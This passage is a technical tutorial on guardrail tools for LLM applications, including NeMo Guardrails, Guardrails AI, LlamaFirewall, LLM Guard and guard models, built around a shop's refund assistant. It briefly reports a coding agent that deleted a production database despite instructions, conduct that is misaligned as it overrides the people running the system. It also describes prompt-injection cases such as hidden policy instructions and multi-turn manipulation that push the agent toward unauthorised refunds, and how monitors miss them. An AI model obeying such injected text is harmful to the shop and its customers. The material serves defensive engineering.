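Repeated scans are still useful because they can catch regressions, where a new version fails and the old one didn't. The probes don't have to represent every possible attack to do this. Suppose the shop switches to a cheaper model and the same scan finds 90 hits instead of 47. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a jump. If the detector's error rates haven't changed, the 43 extra hits correspond to about 49 more successful attacks (43 / (0.90 − 0.03)).

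That condition may not hold after a change of model, because the new one may phrase its refusals differently. If the false positive rate rose from 3% to 7%, a run with the same 20 real successes would produce about 87 hits (18 true and 69 false), and the new model would look much worse even though it was no weaker. The developer should read the new hits before rejecting the model.

The two scans also need the same garak version, probes, detectors and number of tries. Relative grades suit this comparison less well because, according to garak's documentation, frequent updates to the reference models make scans hard to compare. A release gate should compare the new version's hits with the last version's and send any large increase to a person. It shouldn't require zero hits, because even a perfectly safe assistant would produce about 30 per scan with the detector in the worked case.

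A successful PyRIT conversation is harder to turn into a regression test. If the new version answers the first message differently, the attacker's saved second message may no longer make sense. The developer can replay the saved messages as a quick check, but should also give the attacker model the same goal again and run several new conversations.

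## Conversation and action rules in NeMo Guardrails

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails sits between an application and its language model while customers are using it. The developer writes rules, and the package applies them to messages, retrieved text and actions. NVIDIA calls each check a rail, and NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* describes five kinds:

| Rail | When it runs | Possible use in the refund assistant |
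|---|---|---|
| Input | When a message arrives | Reject a jailbreak attempt or mask a card number |
| Dialog | Once the package has labelled what the customer wants | Start the refund procedure |
| Execution | Before and after an action | Refuse to pay $800 |
| Retrieval | After the search step | Drop a policy passage that contains hidden instructions |
| Output | Before the customer reads the reply | Withhold a reply that contradicts the policy |

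A developer can use any of them alone. Input and output rails are the most common, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*.

### A refund rule in Colang

Developers write dialog rails in Colang, a rule language that mixes English with Python. This rule starts a refund when a customer asks for one:

```text
define user ask for refund
  "I want my money back"
  "These boots don't fit. Can I get a refund?"
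  "How do I return my order for a refund?"

define flow refund
  user ask for refund
  $result = execute refund_order
  if $result == "paid"
    bot confirm refund
  else
    bot pass to colleague

define bot pass to colleague
  "A colleague will look at your request and write to you."
```

The three quoted phrases are examples of one intent, "ask for refund". The flow defines what happens after a message with that intent. `refund_order` is an action, a Python function that the shop's developer writes. It takes the order from the page where the customer opened the chat and calculates the sum itself.

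Unlike in the assistant described so far, the model here doesn't write the order number or the amount into a tool call, so an injected instruction can't change the amount from $80 to $800.

### Matching a message to an intent

The rule depends on a message's label, but customers don't label their messages, so the package has to. NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* explains how. The package converts the example phrases into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. It then finds the five examples nearest to the new message and adds them, with their labels, to a prompt. The model uses this prompt to generate a label for the message.

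If a flow exists for that label, it determines the next step. Otherwise the package finds the five most similar flows, and the model predicts a next step from them. For example, if a shop has a rule for refunds but none for exchanges, the model may make up an exchange procedure.

The labelling could start a second refund for "Has my refund arrived?", because that question resembles the examples, and might miss the refund request in "The left heel came off on Tuesday". *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the package's effectiveness depends closely on this nearest-neighbour search. The model can also generate a label that no flow uses, such as "request money back".

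The `embeddings_only` setting saves a model call by taking the label of the nearest example, but the match is still based on similarity.

### One refund through every rail

Suppose a customer writes, "The boots are too tight. Can I have my money back?" The shop uses a language model for its input and output rails and ordinary code for its execution and retrieval rails.

| Step | What happens | Model calls |
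|---|---|---|
| Input rail | A model judges whether the message is an attack | 1 |
| Dialog rail, intent | The model labels the message "ask for refund" | 1 |
| Dialog rail, next step | The flow selects `refund_order` | 0 |
| Execution rail | Code checks the order and the sum, then the action pays $80 | 0 |
| Retrieval rail | Code checks the policy passages found for the reply | 0 |
| Reply | The model writes the confirmation | 1 |
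| Output rail | A model judges the reply | 1 |

That makes four calls. Without rails, the assistant needed two, one for the tool call and one for the reply, so the rails add two. NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts* gives an example in which one intent call took 0.48 seconds and used 524 tokens. At that rate, the customer would wait about a second longer. If no flow had matched, choosing the next step would have taken another call.

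By default, the package searches its document store only just before it writes a reply, which in this flow is after the payment. A retrieval rail that removes an outdated policy passage at that point can correct the reply but not the refund, so the action's own code has to check whether the refund is due.

The developer can avoid the model call for the reply by writing a fixed confirmation message. The package can also get the intent, next step and reply from the model in a single call.

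### Accuracy in the original paper

*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the package and tested its intent matching on 231 messages to a bank, covering 77 intents. NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* later added two Google models. In the right-hand column, a label counts as correct if the defined intent nearest to it is the right one.

| Model and examples | Exact label | Nearest defined intent |
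|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, all examples | 77% | 82% |
| text-davinci-003, three per intent | 65% | not reported |
| text-davinci-003, one per intent | 50% | not reported |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, all examples | 38% | 73% |
| gemini-1.0-pro (2024) | 89% | 88% |
| text-bison (2024) | 85% | 92% |

With so few messages, the 77% has a margin of error of about five points. The bank's 77 intents are also harder to tell apart than the ten or so a shoe shop might need. The most useful result is probably that going from one example per intent to three added 15 points.

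gpt-3.5-turbo did badly on exact labels because it used a wider variety of them. Accepting the nearest defined intent nearly doubled its accuracy, although the same setting could also attach an unrelated message to the refund rule.

The paper also tested input and output checks on 100 harmful and 100 helpful prompts. (It called these checks "execution rails", a term that NVIDIA now uses for checks on actions.) Without rails, text-davinci-003 refused only 24% of the harmful prompts. An input rail raised this to 87%, and adding an output rail raised it to 97%. The share of helpful prompts blocked rose from zero to 3% with the input rail and 5% with both. If a shop received 9,900 harmless messages a month, almost 500 of them would be blocked at the 5% rate.

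gpt-3.5-turbo refused 93% of the harmful prompts by itself, so both rails together added only about six points.

Rebedea and colleagues estimated that chaining three calls, for intent, next step and reply, tripled the delay and cost compared with a single call. They also advised developers to avoid relying on the toolkit alone where possible, especially for safety.

### Newer figures for accuracy and delay

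NVIDIA's documentation still gives intent accuracy for models from 2023 and early 2024. A current model would probably do better. The shop can measure this with the package's `nemoguardrails evaluate topical` command, which holds back some of the example phrases and tests whether the model labels them correctly.

For input and output rails, NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports a test on 215 interactions with a chatbot that answers questions about a company. The main model was Llama 3.1 70B, and NVIDIA added its own guard models one at a time:

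| Guardrails | Violations detected | Average delay | Delay exceeded in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0.91 s | 0.97 s |
| Content moderation | 83.0% | 1.29 s | 1.38 s |
| + jailbreak detection | 89.1% | 1.36 s | 1.45 s |
| + topic control | 98.9% | 1.44 s | 1.66 s |

The 75% caught without guardrails presumably comes from the main model's own refusals. Three guardrails cut the missed share from 25% to about 1% and added half a second of latency. None of these setups included dialog rails, so the half second does not include time for intent matching.

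It is also unclear how many harmless messages the guardrails blocked. NVIDIA uses both "violations detected" and "policy compliance" for the same results in its post, and its *Evaluation Methodology* describes the compliance rate as similar to accuracy. Developers who want precision or recall have to calculate them with other tools.

According to the post, the first guardrail brought the largest gain, but in the table it added 8.0 points and topic control added 9.8. The gain from topic control may not carry over to the refund assistant, because a customer who asks for an undeserved refund is still on topic.

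Some output checks are much faster than a call to a large model. In NVIDIA's fact-checking test, rails checked whether a passage supported an answer. AlignScore, a small model trained for this task, was right 88.5% of the time and took 46 milliseconds per answer, while gemini-1.0-pro was right 92.5% of the time but took 705 milliseconds. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct accepted 31% of the unsupported answers.

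### Rules that hold most of the time

Many of these checks are probabilistic. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) separates hard enforcement, which is deterministic, from soft enforcement, which relies on a model and can't guarantee success. Baracaldo uses the term "Pretty Please" enforcement for writing a rule into a prompt and relying on the model to follow it. Her example is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing.

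A rail that uses a model to check whether a message is an attack offers more protection than a line in the main prompt because the check is separate, but it is still soft enforcement. A Colang flow combines soft and hard enforcement, because the package uses a statistical match to decide whether to start the flow and then follows its steps exactly.

Baracaldo accepts soft enforcement where the rule is vague. No deterministic check can recognise all hateful speech, so a trained classifier is a reasonable choice. She criticises soft enforcement of rules that a developer could have written as exact conditions, such as a refund limit.

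The other criticism is Ramnauth and colleagues' point about harm that builds up over a conversation, which they apply to NeMo Guardrails by name. The original prompt for NeMo's input check contained only the customer's latest message. A customer could mention that a manager called Ana handles exceptions, later say that Ana was very helpful, and finally ask the assistant to process what Ana agreed to, and each message would probably pass the check.

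A custom action in NeMo Guardrails has access to the whole conversation, so a developer could write a rail that reads all of it, but would then have to test that rail on long conversations. NVIDIA's test offers little help, since only about 10% of its 215 interactions had more than one turn. Ramnauth and colleagues propose a second model that observes the whole exchange and can block or redirect the next reply, though they concede that this gives no absolute guarantee either.

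Defenders of rails can reply that no single check has to be reliable if several imperfect ones catch different problems. The figures above support this for ordinary violations, but they don't show how well the same checks would work against someone who keeps rewording a request until it gets through. Layering works well for catching misleading replies, which have no exact test, but a few lines of code are a better check on the refund itself.

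### A permission check on the refund

The function below decides whether the shop pays. `lock_order`, `days_since`, `staff_approved` and `send_payment` stand for the shop's own code.

```python
def pay_refund(customer_id, order_id, amount, approval=None):
    with lock_order(order_id) as order:
        if order is None or order.customer_id != customer_id:
            return "refused"
        total = order.refunded + amount
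        if amount <= 0 or total > order.paid:
            return "refused"
        if days_since(order.delivered) > 30:
            return "refused"
        if total > 100 and not staff_approved(approval, order_id, amount):
            return "needs approval"
        send_payment(order_id, amount)
        order.refunded = total
        return "paid"
```

The `customer_id` must come from the login session. If the model supplied it, a customer could claim to be someone else and pass the ownership check. The lock makes simultaneous requests for the same order run one at a time, so the same remaining balance can't be spent twice.

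The function adds up earlier refunds, so it stops the third $40 refund on an $80 order. It also stops customers from avoiding the $100 approval rule by splitting a large refund into small ones. Each approval applies to one order and one amount, so the assistant can't use it for a different refund.

The same requirements look quite different to a language check:

| Requirement | Language check | Permission check in code |
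|---|---|---|
| Refunds never exceed the price paid | Can misread the amount or miss earlier refunds | Enforces it |
| The order belongs to the customer | Has only the customer's word | Enforces it through the login |
| Staff approve refunds above $100 | Can be fooled by a claim of approval | Enforces approval, but can't make staff read the request |
| Delivery was at most 30 days ago | May accept a false date | Enforces it if the recorded date is right |
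| The boots are unworn | Can judge only the customer's description | Can hold the payment until staff inspect the boots |
| The reply explains the policy correctly | Catches some errors | Can enforce it only with fixed messages |

If the model mislabels "Has my refund arrived?" as a request, as in the earlier example, the code in `pay_refund` blocks a second refund because the shop has already returned the full $80.

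The function's conditions wouldn't stop a valid refund that the customer never requested. If someone asks, "What would happen if I wanted a refund?" and the model gives the question the same label as a refund request, every condition may still be true. A confirmation button on the website would prevent such a refund, as long as the website's code, rather than the model, records the click.

Code is also rigid. A customer whose heel breaks on day 40 may deserve a refund, but the function rejects the request. The developer could instead have the function return "needs approval" for late requests, so that a person can make an exception.

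### Checking the model's own tool calls

If the shop instead lets the model write tool calls, NeMo Guardrails has a separate check for them. According to NVIDIA's *Tool Calling*, the package compares each call with a list of allowed tools and each argument with a JSON Schema, a standard description of the permitted data. The check makes no extra model calls, and it blocks the request if it finds a violation or can't read the call.

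A schema with a maximum of $200 would stop an $800 refund. The application declares its tools with each request, so the developer could also list only the logged-in customer's order numbers as permitted values. However, three $80 refunds would each fit the schema, so the payment function still has to check the total. A companion check on tool results covers only their structure, so a hidden instruction in a well-formed result would pass.

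The developer also has to make sure the checks run. The package has two engines. LLMRails supports all five kinds of rail, while IORails is faster but lacks dialog, retrieval and execution rails. *Tool Calling* says that tool call validation works only on IORails, but NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* lists it for both. A developer who wants Colang flows and validated tool calls together can send a forbidden call through their own setup to check that it is blocked.

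A misspelled name in the configuration can turn off the tool checks with only a warning in the log. Setting `require_iorails=True` makes the package raise an error instead. The package's `check()` method, which tests messages without generating a reply, doesn't run tool checks, so a passing result doesn't show that they work.

According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.24.0 fixed two faults of this kind. The package had treated some unreadable content-safety results as passes, and a server endpoint could return a pass when the requested rails could not run. A regression test should therefore include messages and calls that the rails must block.

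A check covers only the actions that pass through it. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes how a company can define its rules once by applying the package at a shared gateway for its agents' tool calls. The shop can similarly route all refunds through `pay_refund` by giving only that function the payment credentials and making its staff's own software use it too.

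## Output validation with Guardrails AI

To check a refund, a function such as `pay_refund` needs an order number and an amount in a form it can read, but a model may write "about eighty dollars" or leave out the order number. Guardrails AI, a package from a company of the same name, checks a model's output against conditions the developer sets. A guard wraps the call to the model, validators test the output, and a failure action determines what happens if a test fails.

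### A schema for a refund decision

In this version of the shop's assistant, the model proposes a refund as structured data, and the shop's code passes the proposal to `pay_refund`.

```python
from pydantic import BaseModel, Field
from guardrails import Guard
from guardrails_ai.regex_match import RegexMatch
from guardrails_ai.valid_choices import ValidChoices
from guardrails_ai.valid_range import ValidRange

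REASONS = ["too_small", "too_large", "faulty", "other"]

class Refund(BaseModel):
    order: str = Field(
        description="Order number, four digits",
        validators=[RegexMatch(regex=r"\d{4}", on_fail="reask")],
    )
    amount: int = Field(
        description="Sum in whole dollars",
        validators=[ValidRange(min=1, max=200, on_fail="exception")],
    )
    reason: str = Field(
        description="One of: " + ", ".join(REASONS),
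        validators=[ValidChoices(choices=REASONS, on_fail="reask")],
    )

guard = Guard.for_pydantic(output_class=Refund)
```

The class uses Pydantic, a Python library for declaring the fields a piece of data must have and their types. The validators also require the order number to have four digits, the amount to be between $1 and $200, and the reason to come from a fixed list.

The developer then calls `guard()` with a model name, the messages and `num_reasks=1`, which allows one more attempt. The guard sends the request, runs the validators on the model's output and returns the result.

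### What happens after a failed check

Each validator has its own failure action. The table shows how the actions described in Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* would apply to a proposed refund of $800.

| Action | Effect on the $800 proposal |
|---|---|
| `exception` | Raises an error, so the code stops before the payment |
| `reask` | Sends the model an error message and asks for a new output |
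| `fix` | Replaces the amount with a value that the validator supplies |
| `filter` | Drops the amount and keeps the order number and reason |
| `refrain` | Returns nothing |
| `noop` | Records the failure and lets the $800 through |
| `fix_reask` | Repairs the amount, checks it again and asks the model only if it still fails |
| A custom function | Runs the developer's own code on the failed value |

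The default for `on_fail` is `noop`. In an example from Guardrails AI, a validator finds a name and an email address in a message, the result's `validation_passed` field is false, and the text comes out unchanged. If the shop's developer forgot to set `on_fail` and never read `validation_passed`, the code would pass the $800 on to the payment function.

Repairs can produce an output that passes the check but is still wrong. If the range validator's repair lowered every excessive amount to the maximum, a proposed $800 refund for an $80 pair of boots would become $200. In a milder example from the documentation, a validator deletes swear words and turns "damn you!" into "you!". Filtering is also risky, because the code that receives an order number without an amount might treat it as a request for a full refund. For payments, `exception` is the safest choice.

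### Exact conditions and estimates

The three validators in the schema run ordinary code. Combined with an action that stops the output, they guarantee that no amount outside the range gets past the guard, but nothing beyond the written condition. The swear-word validator in the documentation searches for two lower-case words, so it would pass the capitalized "Damn you!"

Other validators use a trained classifier or a language model to judge toxicity, politeness or whether a source text supports a claim. *The Guardrails Hub*, Guardrails AI's catalogue, labels many of these "ML" or "LLM". Such validators can miss an insult, and a small change in wording may change the result. Ramnauth and colleagues point out that any guarantee from such a framework depends on how reliable each validator is, and that many validators are themselves learned and prone to error.

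A few validators rely on an outside service. The one for postal addresses uses Google Maps to check whether an address exists. The result can change when Google updates its data, and the shop would be sending customers' addresses to another company.

### How much asking again helps

Suppose 5% of the model's outputs are malformed. If each retry fails independently of the attempt before it, the share still malformed after k retries is

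remaining share = 0.05^(k + 1)

One retry reduces the rate of malformed outputs from 5% to 0.05² = 0.25%, and two reduce it to about 0.01%. At 20,000 requests a month, one retry would reduce the malformed outputs from 1,000 to 50, and the shop would pay for only 5% more calls.

Independence is a strong assumption, because the cause of a failure often persists across attempts. Suppose the shop's oldest orders have five-digit numbers, and 4% of requests concern one of them. The correct number for these orders fails the four-digit check on every attempt. If another 1% of requests fail at random, just over 4% of outputs still fail after one retry, instead of the 0.25% expected under independence. The model might also drop a digit to pass the check, which would be worse because the shortened number could belong to another customer.

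Even if the schema is right, repeating the same request may not help. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) notes that at temperature zero a model gives the same reply to the same input. It recommends adding the faulty reply and a statement of what was wrong with it to the new prompt, limiting the number of attempts, and stopping if the model repeats itself. Guardrails AI's `reask` follows part of this advice by adding the validator's error message to the new request.

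However, the error message can be incomplete. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models with Pydantic schemas written into the prompt. The code checked each output and allowed up to three retries, each with the error message attached. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 (28%) failed. That rate reflects the particular schemas and questions tested and does not predict the shop's failure rate. The test also used Pydantic directly, without Guardrails AI.

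In 681 of the failures, the model had wrapped its data in a Markdown code fence, the marks that set off code in formatted text. Removing the fence made only 48% of these outputs valid. The rest also broke a length limit or a pattern, but the error message covered only the unreadable format, so a model that fixed just the reported error would fail again. Stripping the fence with ordinary code before validation takes less compute than asking the model again, and it reveals the other fault immediately.

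The cost of retries also varies between models. In one of Verma's tasks, which required three valid outputs in a row, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 3.04 attempts per run and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.96. The extra attempts can offset much of a cheaper model's price advantage.

Retries can also make an imperfect validator less effective. Suppose the assistant invents a payment date on every attempt, and a model-based validator catches 80% of such claims. With a single attempt, an invented date gets through 20% of the time. With two retries, that rises to 49% (1 − 0.8³) if the validator's errors are independent. The shop would do better to send the reply to a person after the first or second failure.

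Developers should log how often the retries themselves fail. If half of them fail, one retry reduces a 5% failure rate to 2.5%, and they should look for a fault in the schema or the prompt before allowing more attempts.

### A wrong amount in the right format

Suppose the boots cost $80 and the model generates a proposal to refund $180. The proposal passes validation because the amount is a whole number between 1 and 200. Since no check fails, no retry starts.

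An error message can even lead the model to produce such an amount. If a retry prompt included the range validator's message that the maximum was $200, the model might return $200. This is another reason for the schema above to raise an error for a bad amount instead of retrying.

In *Type-Checked Compliance*, Rashie (2026) makes a broader objection to Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails, arguing that classifiers and format checks cannot enforce rules that depend on several variables. One example is a bank's rule against trades worth more than 10% of its available capital that day. Rashie proposes translating such policies into Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs, and allowing an action only if Lean can prove that it complies.

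The objection holds for ready-made validators such as `ValidRange`, but developers can write their own. A custom validator in Guardrails AI receives the value and a dictionary of extra data, so the shop's code could supply the order's remaining balance and reject any larger refund. That comparison takes one line of Python and doesn't need a theorem prover. Formal proof might be worth the effort for a bank with hundreds of interacting rules, although Rashie concedes that translating English into Lean is the system's main weak point.

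The custom validator can't replace the check in `pay_refund`, which also locks the order against simultaneous refunds. A mistaken $60 refund on the $80 boots would pass both checks, because the shop sometimes gives partial refunds. To catch that error, the code would have to calculate the amount itself, as the Colang version did.

### Formats enforced during generation

Many model providers offer a structured-output mode that can enforce a format while the model is writing, usually through constrained decoding. At each step, the software removes every token that would break the format, and the model chooses from the rest. After `"amount":`, for instance, it could choose a digit but not the word "about". This prevents most malformed outputs, so the shop doesn't pay to retry them.

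It is less certain how much of a schema the provider enforces. Verma notes that JSON Schema support differs between implementations, and that providers' modes vary in how strictly they apply a schema. An output can also stop before it is complete if it reaches the length limit.

| Condition | Enforced during generation? | What a later check adds |
|---|---|---|
| The amount is a whole number | Yes | Little, unless the output was cut short |
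| The order number has four digits | Only if the provider supports patterns | An exact test |
| The refund fits the order's remaining balance | No, the balance is in the shop's database | An exact test, if the code looks up the balance |
| The stated reason matches the customer's message | No | A model's estimate |

Rules that compare fields are also checked after generation. According to Verma, JSON Schema has no equivalent of Pydantic's cross-field checks, so a provider cannot enforce them during generation.

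An enforced format can hide a problem that a malformed output would have revealed. If a customer asks for a refund without giving an order number, and the schema requires a four-digit number, the model has to make one up. The developer should let the field be empty and have the assistant ask for the number.

If the shop uses one provider and its only structured output is this small refund proposal, the provider's mode and `pay_refund` may be enough. Guardrails AI is more useful when a team wants to run the same checks on models from several companies, or to check free text as well as data.

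### The company's own measurements

Guardrails AI's *Introducing the AI Guardrails Index* (2025) announced a comparison of more than 20 products in six categories. The company ran the test itself, and its own validators rank first in all six categories of the *AI Guardrails Index*, with scores from 0.65 for finding personal data to 0.93 for keeping to permitted topics. The results date from February 2025, so current versions may perform differently.

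Unsupported claims are the category closest to the shop's invented payment date. On 693 samples in this category, Guardrails AI reports a score of 0.766 for its ProvenanceLLM validator and 0.752 for MiniCheck, a model from Bespoke Labs. A gap that small could be chance. The difference in speed is much larger, at 4.27 for ProvenanceLLM and 0.69 for MiniCheck. The page gives these times in milliseconds, but they are probably seconds, because ProvenanceLLM calls a language model. A customer would notice the extra wait, so MiniCheck looks like the better choice for a live chat.

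In Guardrails AI's test, checking for personal data took 0.65 seconds on an ordinary processor and 0.07 seconds on a graphics processor (GPU). In the same test, Microsoft's Presidio caught only 39% of the personal data. Guardrails AI's `DetectPII` validator is built on Presidio, so a developer should test it on the shop's own messages before relying on it.

According to Guardrails AI, some validator models take tens of seconds to run without a GPU. Checks that run only ordinary code, such as the three in the refund schema, avoid this delay. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) report in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that guardrails built on large language models are typically five to ten times slower than classifiers. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells a competing product.

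### The Hub after August 2026

In late November 2026, the Guardrails Hub still listed 65 validators, but developers now install them as ordinary packages from PyPI, the public index of Python software. For example, developers install the range check with `pip install guardrails-ai-valid-range` and no longer need an account key. Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.11.0* set 6 August as the final cutoff for the private registry behind the Hub and for the `guardrails hub install` command. Older tutorials that import from `guardrails.hub` are out of date.

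The company also set 6 August as the shutdown date for the servers that ran some validators' models for users. *Latency and usability upgrades for ML-based validators* (Navani, 2024) had recommended this service because its GPUs were far faster than the company's own laptops. Developers who relied on it now have to run the models on their own machines or host an endpoint themselves, and without a GPU the same validator may be too slow for a live chat.

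The old install command also had a security flaw. In versions up to 0.6.7, it could run a script named in a validator's listing without proper checks, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-31233 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. PyPI packages carry risks too. NIST records that an attacker published a malicious version of Guardrails AI there in May. The shop's developer should therefore pin the exact versions of the package and each validator, and after every upgrade send the guard an $800 proposal to confirm that it still raises an error.

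## Detecting harmful text with LlamaFirewall, LLM Guard and guard models

Developers use trained detectors to flag abusive replies and find instructions hidden in a policy document. The LlamaFirewall and LLM Guard packages each run several detectors on a model's inputs and outputs. The shop's code can also call a guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, directly.

### Three scanners in LlamaFirewall

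*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's package for protecting agents. The package's first scanner, PromptGuard 2, is a small classifier that checks text from users or tools for explicit jailbreak wording, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. It comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), both small enough to run on an ordinary processor.

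The first PromptGuard was also designed to detect any text that might divert an agent from its task. It raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted. "Send this file to the supplier" can be an attack or a normal request, depending on the conversation. Meta therefore limited PromptGuard 2 to explicit jailbreaks and used a second scanner, AlignmentCheck, for the harder task of detecting diversions.

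AlignmentCheck uses a large language model as a judge. After each step the agent takes, the judge receives the user's original request, the agent's earlier steps and its latest action, and checks whether the action serves the request. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on the boots in order 1042, and the policy document contains a politely worded instruction to refund order 1043 as well. PromptGuard may well miss that instruction. But when the assistant calls the refund tool for order 1043, AlignmentCheck can flag the call because the customer never asked for that refund.

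This comparison doesn't protect the shop from a dishonest customer. If she asks for a refund on boots delivered 45 days ago, paying it matches her request, so the permission check in `pay_refund` has to block it.

An attacker can also try to inject instructions into the judge. To reduce this risk, Meta withholds tool outputs from the judge, but a hidden instruction would still reach it if the agent repeated that instruction in its reasoning. The standard prompt includes an instruction to treat doubtful actions as harmless, so the judge raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks.

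The third scanner, CodeShield, searches code an agent writes for insecure patterns without running it. For example, a coding agent might visit a popular web page and copy a database query that lets any website visitor add their own commands. The page contains no prompt injection, so the other two scanners have nothing to find. On hand-labelled samples, CodeShield had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%, so it missed about one insecure sample in five. The refund assistant writes no code, so the shop can leave this scanner off.

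### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Meta tested the first two scanners on AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs 97 realistic agent tasks with injection attacks.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| No scanner | 17.63% | 47.73% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.53% | 47.01% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.89% | 43.09% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.68% |

Together the scanners cut successful attacks by 90%. They also lowered task completion from 47.73% to 42.68%, which means they stopped about 11% of the tasks that would have succeeded. AlignmentCheck caused nearly all of this loss. If the refund assistant lost the same share, about 106 of every 1,000 customers it would have helped would leave without an answer.

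These figures come from recorded conversations with ten models. Chennabasappa and colleagues ran the scanners over the recordings and counted a task as lost if either scanner raised a false alarm. A live agent could sometimes drop the suspicious text and continue the task, so the true loss may be smaller. The researchers acknowledge that the recordings contain only one narrow kind of attack. The recordings come from models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The 17.63% baseline is therefore a poor guide to how often attacks succeed against current models.

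### LLM Guard's chain of scanners

LLM Guard checks individual texts. It has 15 scanners for prompts and 20 for replies (Cankurt, *LLM Guard*). Each scanner handles one risk, such as toxic language, leaked passwords or prompt injection, and the developer chooses which to run. If a customer enters her card number, the `Anonymize` scanner replaces it with a placeholder before the model receives the message. A second scanner can restore the number in the reply.

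Separate scanners are easy to test and replace, and the result shows which one flagged the text. But no scanner in the chain compares the assistant's actions with the customer's request. A tool call that refunds the wrong order would pass because it contains no password or insult.

The scanners run one after another, so their delays add up. If three scanners take 50, 100 and 400 milliseconds, the customer waits 550 milliseconds. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM system that runs all its detectors at the same time, which would cut the wait to 400 milliseconds. But then no detector can use text that another has already cleaned.

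LLM Guard also leaves the decision to block a message to the application. Its `scan_prompt` function returns the cleaned text, each scanner's pass or fail result, and a dictionary of each scanner's risk score, in that order. A developer who mistakes the dictionary of risk scores for the verdict will never block anything, because Python treats any non-empty dictionary as true. The sample code in *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a migration guide by Ben, contains this error. The guide comes from Grepture, which sells a competing product.

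Protect AI no longer maintains LLM Guard. In January 2024 the company announced that it had bought Laiyer AI, the package's original developer, and Palo Alto Networks later bought Protect AI. The last release, version 0.3.16, came out in May 2025. According to Ben, the repository became read-only on 9 July 2026. Cankurt, who reports Protect AI's notice that it has also stopped maintaining the package's models, recommends NeMo Guardrails or Guardrails AI for new projects.

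The package still installs from PyPI, so a developer who follows an old tutorial may not notice. The maintainers of a fork, LLM Guard Rails, describe it as actively maintained and list several security fixes. Because these are the maintainers' own claims, the shop should check who publishes the fork and how often before installing it. Besides updating the code, somebody has to retrain the classifiers as attacks change.

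### From a policy to a label

A guard model receives a prompt that contains a policy and the text to check, and it generates a label. The four best-known families differ in who writes the policy:

| Guard model | Policy | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta) | Meta's list of harmful categories | Safe or unsafe |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | Alibaba's list of harmful categories | Safe, controversial or unsafe |
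| Granite Guardian (IBM) | One risk per call, such as a jailbreak | Yes or no |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Written by the developer | Set by the developer's policy |

*AprielGuard* (2025), a ServiceNow paper about a competing guard model, reports that Granite Guardian needs five calls to check a message for five risks, and that gpt-oss-safeguard has no default policy, so the developer has to write one before using it. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists gpt-oss-safeguard as explaining its verdicts, unlike Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard.

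For the shop, the guard model's policy matters more than its size. A reply that promises a refund after 60 days contains nothing violent or hateful, so Llama Guard would correctly label it safe. The developer could instead give gpt-oss-safeguard the rule "flag any promise of a refund more than 30 days after delivery". The prompt would also need to include the delivery date, because the model couldn't apply the rule reliably without it.

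### What a threshold changes

Before a guard model writes its label, it computes a raw score for each possible next token. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, show how to turn the scores for the two labels into a probability:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

Here z is the raw score. The software flags the text if p(unsafe) is at or above the threshold. Suppose a message scores 1.2 for "unsafe" and 2.0 for "safe". Then p(unsafe) is 3.32 / (7.39 + 3.32) ≈ 0.31, so the message passes at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.3.

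Some products offer "low" and "high" settings instead of a number, and the developer should check whether these refer to sensitivity or to the threshold. High sensitivity means more flags, both correct and false, but a high threshold means fewer.

Like the weights in G-Eval, the 0.31 isn't a real-world probability, so the shop should set the threshold using its own traffic. The developer scores 1,000 harmless messages and picks the value that only ten of them exceed, for a false positive rate of about 1% (plausibly between 0.5% and 1.8%, given the sample size). The developer then measures recall at that threshold on a set of labelled attacks.

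Qwen3Guard offers a coarser setting through its middle label, "controversial", which the application treats as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. Wang and Li report F1 scores for the 8-billion-parameter model on two sets of English prompts. On ToxicChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots, loose mode scored 82.8 and strict mode 68.9. On Aegis, loose mode scored 76.0 and strict mode 91.4. People labelled the two datasets by different standards, so neither mode is better in general.

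Wang and Li, who developed a rival guard model, criticise Qwen3Guard for offering only these two modes. The objection is probably too strong, because a developer who hosts the model can read the token probabilities for the label and set a threshold on them.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose attacks are ten times rarer than in the earlier example of a month's messages, and the shop's parent company receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are malicious. A detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% produces

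true alarms = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alarms = 99,900 × 0.01 = 999

share of alarms that are real = 90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8.3%

About eleven of every twelve people the detector stops are honest customers. At the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be real. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, cites earlier research that for this reason made a very low false positive rate a primary requirement.

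An alarm can still be useful if it triggers a milder response than blocking. For example, the application could turn off the refund tool for the rest of the conversation and let the assistant keep answering questions. An honest customer would then have to wait for staff to handle her refund, and an attacker couldn't use the assistant to steal one.

### Adding a second detector

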